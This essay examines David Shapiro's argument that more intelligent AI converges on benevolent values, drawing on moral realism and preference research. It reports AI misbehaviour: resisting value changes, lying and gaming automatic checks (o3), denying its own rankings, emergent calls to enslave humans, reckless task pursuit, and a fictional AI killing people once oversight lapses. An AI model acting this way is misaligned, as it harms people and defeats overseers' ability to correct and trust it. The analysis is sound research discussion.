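In April 2025 Shapiro said he had left the AI safety movement after finding thought experiments but no hard data. Two days later he published *Who Watches the Watchers?*, a novella about a benevolent superintelligence called Helios. Helios slowly drifts from helping humanity survive to optimizing for coherence, and after people stop checking on it, it euthanizes them without malice. The story is odd because Shapiro had just recommended coherence as the route to good values. In the appendices he called such a drift more plausible than a sudden takeover but still unlikely, because society would have many different AI systems, habits of scrutiny and failsafes, all of which lie outside the machine's own values.

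By 2026 he was using several approaches at once. On February 5 he argued that agents need the three imperatives as constitutional values, since most agents will never deal with a human. On February 23 he returned to domestication, now naming four pressures on AI: usefulness, cost, speed and whether it "wants to be used". He argued that the control problem never arises, because people and AI shape each other continuously. In *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence*, written as daveshap, he called the usual picture of humans and AI as separate sides "adversarial thinking dressed up as caution". He also criticized developers for building static lists of values into models, less than three weeks after recommending constitutional values for agents. The two positions are compatible if an agent can revise how it applies the imperatives, as he has always wanted, but someone would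 then have to make sure the revisions are good.

In April 2026 Shapiro distinguished human supremacy, meaning greater ability, from what he called principality, the right to set values and give orders. He argued that machines may end human supremacy, but that giving up principality would still be a human choice. This is hard to reconcile with his hope, 14 months earlier, that AI would resist human control.

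## Do intelligent systems converge on benevolent values?

Shapiro's claim that smarter AI will also be kinder AI is a form of value convergence, on which sufficiently intelligent systems tend towards the same values. Written out as an argument for the discovery sense of axiomatic alignment, it needs four steps:

1. More intelligent systems form more accurate and coherent beliefs. (Shapiro states this.)
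2. Accurate and coherent beliefs include the primary axioms, or show them to be useful. (Shapiro states roughly the first half, since he thinks coherence leads to valuing conscious life. The second half comes from his community's guide.)
3. A system that accepts an axiom will act on it. (Supplied. The guide assumes it.)
4. Acting on the axioms is good for humans. (Supplied. Without it, an AI could have excellent values and people could still lose out.)

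### Better beliefs

The step from intelligence to accurate beliefs is called epistemic convergence. *Epistemic Convergence*, a guide by Shapiro's community, GATO, describes it as a tendency of all sufficiently advanced agents towards a shared understanding of reality. Hundreds of people have contributed to GATO's website, according to its *AI Coordination Strategy*, so the guide's wording isn't necessarily Shapiro's. But the phrase also appears in Video Highlight's summary of his February 2025 video, so he probably uses it too.

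The reasoning is that false beliefs get in the way of almost any goal. Two AIs that plan shipping routes, one trained in Chinese and one in English, both need to know where the Suez Canal is. *An ontology of representations* describes a similar idea from machine learning research. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that sufficiently powerful learners converge on the same statistical model of an underlying reality.

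Coherence is separate from truth, since an elaborate conspiracy theory can be coherent and false. Shapiro expects AI to become coherent because a language model learns by predicting the next word, which it can't do well without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible for beliefs, but it is less obvious that a more capable agent always acts more coherently. A company with 100,000 employees can do far more than its ten founders could, yet its departments often work against each other. Still, the claim about coherence is the strongest part of Shapiro's argument.

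### From facts to values

Two agents can agree on the facts and still have different values, as when a doctor and a poisoner agree on how much of a drug is fatal. GATO concedes this, warning that human and AI values may stay misaligned even after humans and AI reach a similar understanding of reality.

*Societal and technological progress*, an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the stronger idea the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability will end up with the same beliefs, values or plans. The essay questions this idea, which it attributes to much of the thinking on AI alignment. A commenter on the essay objected that few rationalists believe it about values, which are "free parameters in rational behavior".

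Shapiro tries to derive values from facts by appealing to coherence. According to Video Highlight, he treated a model's tendency to value some people's lives above others' as an inconsistency that would disappear in smarter models. He was encouraged by Claude's ability to find flaws in its own evaluations. *Coherence The Great Attractor* (2025), a Christian transhumanist's blog post about the video, describes the expected result as an AI that abandons partisanship and nationalism and comes to favor preserving and expanding conscious life.

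Coherent preferences can still be awful. In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they are complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An AI that trades ten American lives for one Japanese life can meet both conditions. Shapiro presumably wants more than coherence, perhaps that an AI should treat two people alike unless it can name a relevant difference between them. That would rule out the unequal exchange rate, but an AI could also treat everyone alike by giving every human life a value of zero, as the paperclip machine does.

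"Coherence" leaves open much about which values an AI would converge on. For example, the blog post's author concluded that a maximally coherent AI would come to resemble Jesus Christ, but a reader with other ideals could probably conclude that it would come to embody those instead.

The guide to axiomatic alignment suggests that an AI may also accept the axioms because they help it operate. This is a strong reason to accept "understanding is good" but a much weaker one to accept "suffering is bad", because treating people well is useful to an AI only while it depends on them. After that, the AI would have reason to be kind only if kindness helped it in some other way or if it valued kindness for its own sake.

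### Moral realism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If "suffering is bad" is true in this sense, there would no longer be a gap between facts and values, and a system that keeps improving its beliefs might discover that suffering is bad much as it discovers facts about physics.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad who until recently directed the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, has developed a version of this view independently of Shapiro. Vals interviewed him about it in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. Dalrymple expects independent minds to discover and broadly agree on principles based on valuing consciousness, compassion and the relief of suffering, which comes close to the first primary axiom. He doesn't expect them all to agree on "one man, one vote", because some minds are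 hard to count as individuals.

Davidad's explanation is that every computable universe exists, and that minds in some universes choose which others to simulate. He thinks these minds favor ways of living that the largest coalition of them would support, and that "ethical" refers to those ways of living. A mind that reflects on this has a reason to join the coalition, but the reason only motivates a mind that accepts the metaphysics and wants something the coalition can offer. Vals also pointed out that theories of this kind have no track record of leading people to good decisions. Davidad replied that he holds the theory because it best explains puzzles such as why anything exists.

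Shapiro doesn't think intelligence alone is enough to make an AI benevolent. About 14 years ago he wasn't worried about AI because he believed in a "natural attractor in mind-space". When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Shapiro concluded that strategic ability could develop without wisdom. He now cites AlphaZero, a related program trained from scratch, as a model of how to build a cold, amoral optimizer. Today's language models seem safer to him because they learn from human literature before they start pursuing goals.

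This conflicts with what Shapiro recommended in the February 2025 video. According to Video Highlight, he called for reinforcement learning that rewards coherence, and praised self-play, in which a system trains against itself without human feedback. Davidad thinks that training a language model this way from a random start would make good values almost impossibly hard to reach. Shapiro may have meant self-play by a model that had already read human text. In that case their views are closer, but much of what Shapiro attributes to intelligence would come from the text.

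### Knowing and caring

In 2023 a LessWrong commenter who had watched Shapiro explain his imperatives found "a small ray of hope" in language models' understanding of ethics. Citing the orthogonality thesis, the commenter added that a system can understand ethics without caring about it.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists several gifted scientists who did or supported terrible things, including the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to strangers, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii, who ran lethal experiments on prisoners for Japan. These cases show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, even among people, who share a biology and grow up around other humans. A few cases can't show how common such people are, though, and intelligence might still make decency somewhat more likely in humans.

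A moral realist can reply that these men never fully grasped that what they did was wrong, because anyone who sees that suffering is bad will be moved to prevent it. This reply supports one step of Shapiro's argument but weakens another. If accepting an axiom includes being moved by it, then a system that accepts "suffering is bad" will act on it, at least when nothing else outweighs it. But accurate beliefs about the world no longer seem enough to produce that kind of acceptance. If accepting the axiom only means agreeing with the sentence, current models already accept it, and we still don't know how they will act.

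### Good for whom?

People could still lose out to an AI that accepts the axioms and acts on them if both want the same resources, as in the energy example. Davidad counts a version of this among the remaining ways things could go wrong. One danger raised in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, is competition for land between solar farms and food crops.

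Shapiro is hopeful about a future that many people would not call good for humans, so it matters what "benevolent" means. He puts the chance of doom below 5%, down from above 70% in 2022, yet he considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. He also told Vals that keeping recognizably human systems in control of the far future would be a mistake. An AI could find the true morality, if there is one, and act on it in ways that most living people would reject.

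The best reply is that both sides gain from cooperating, because conflict is wasteful and trade lets each side use what the other does well. Davidad expects many aligned AIs to form a defensive coalition, use formal proofs to show one another that they can be trusted, and contain rogue AIs. He thinks good AIs will combine more easily because they will resemble each other. *Varieties of doom* similarly suggests that a superintelligence whose mind works somewhat like ours may see other minds it can talk to as close kin, but it acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed, since people are not nice to all other people.

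How much cooperation can help depends on the balance of power. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge distinguished "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it far exceeds all others, from "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. Competing AIs need partners more than a single dominant system does, though not necessarily human ones. The LessWrong commenter doubted that even friendly AIs would save us in a world of rivals, because an AI willing to burn everything for a simple goal has an edge over one with more to protect. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since a coalition can outnumber a single ruthless AI, but people could still be harmed in the fight.

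### What larger models prefer

The research that encouraged Shapiro is the most direct evidence available on whether models' values converge. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders so that a model that always picked "A" would not appear to have a real preference.

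They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favored it, and allowed each utility to vary around an average:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If both variances are 0.5 and x's average utility is one point higher than y's, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

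The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across different model families. Shapiro's argument needs this convergence, but models could also converge on bad values. Larger models mostly disliked gaining power by force, which is reassuring. They were also less willing to have their values changed, which is good only if those values are good. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It may deny ranking nationalities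 if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping data. If so, the convergence is weak evidence about the discovery sense, since students who read the same textbook also give similar answers. The models still had these values after the usual efforts to make them harmless, so developers had not yet fully achieved alignment in the training sense. In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, built from US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, even in new scenarios.

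### Do these preferences guide behavior?

Critics doubt that forced choices reveal values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined whether the results of surveys of models' cultural values hold up when the test design changes, extend to other issues and respond reliably to prompting, and found significant limitations. The paper studied cultural surveys, so its criticism applies to *Utility Engineering* only by analogy. Asking each question in both orders also addresses one source of instability.

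*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a more damaging result about motivation. Researchers offered models outcomes they appeared to prefer, then measured how well the models did on four writing tasks, including persuasive essays and grant abstracts. None of the models reliably wrote better for a preferred outcome. Other cues did change the quality of the writing, so the models were not already doing their best.

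In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Huang and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between different models' stated values, far more than between people's, but the models' behavior often didn't match those values. Yamin and colleagues studied models' choices rather than their stated preferences and found only moderate coherence.

These results weaken the alarming and hopeful readings of *Utility Engineering* equally. If GPT-4o's stated preference for its own well-being doesn't motivate it, then a stated concern for suffering may not either. That is a problem for both senses of axiomatic alignment, because an axiom has to affect what the system does, whether a developer trained it in or the AI found it. But the writing experiment tested only one way a preference could matter, and a model that ignores a promised reward might still refuse to help someone build a weapon.

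### Training for better and worse

The best-supported reply to all this is that language models learn from human text, which contains a great deal of moral thought as well as cruelty. Davidad argues that models therefore start out slightly inclined towards good, and that suitable training can make them more so. He bases this partly on his own long conversations with models, which he says began to show wisdom in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

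Shapiro's observations don't show values improving steadily with intelligence. He called OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar" and blamed training that rewarded it for passing automatic checks, and he considered Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction. If he judged these models correctly, what developers reward matters at least as much as how capable the model is. He also admits that his evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer the evidence". The AI model Fable 5, which wrote the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's episode, offered a rival explanation for why it agreed with him, which is that it might be reflecting very accurately what wise-sounding people approve of.

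Human text may also be a worse source of values than davidad hopes. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Training data drawn from the writing of 1750, for example, would have included plenty of support for slavery.

Good behavior can also be undone quite easily. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The broader misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure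 code for a security class, so the apparent intent mattered more than the code.

This result bears mainly on the training sense. It counts against the stability of trained axioms, because training on a narrow set of examples changed the model's behavior in general. But if harmful behavior can spread this way, helpful behavior might too, which is roughly what RLHI would need. The result is a weaker but real problem for the discovery sense, because GPT-4o was capable enough to identify enslaving people as wrong, and that ability did not prevent a small amount of bad training from changing its behavior.

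The problem also occurs in models that researchers haven't deliberately corrupted. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that capable Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic trains these models at length to behave well, so the finding is evidence against the idea that alignment in the training sense is already complete. It can't establish what an AI would come to value without such training, but it fits poorly with the hope that carelessness about harm disappears as models get smarter.
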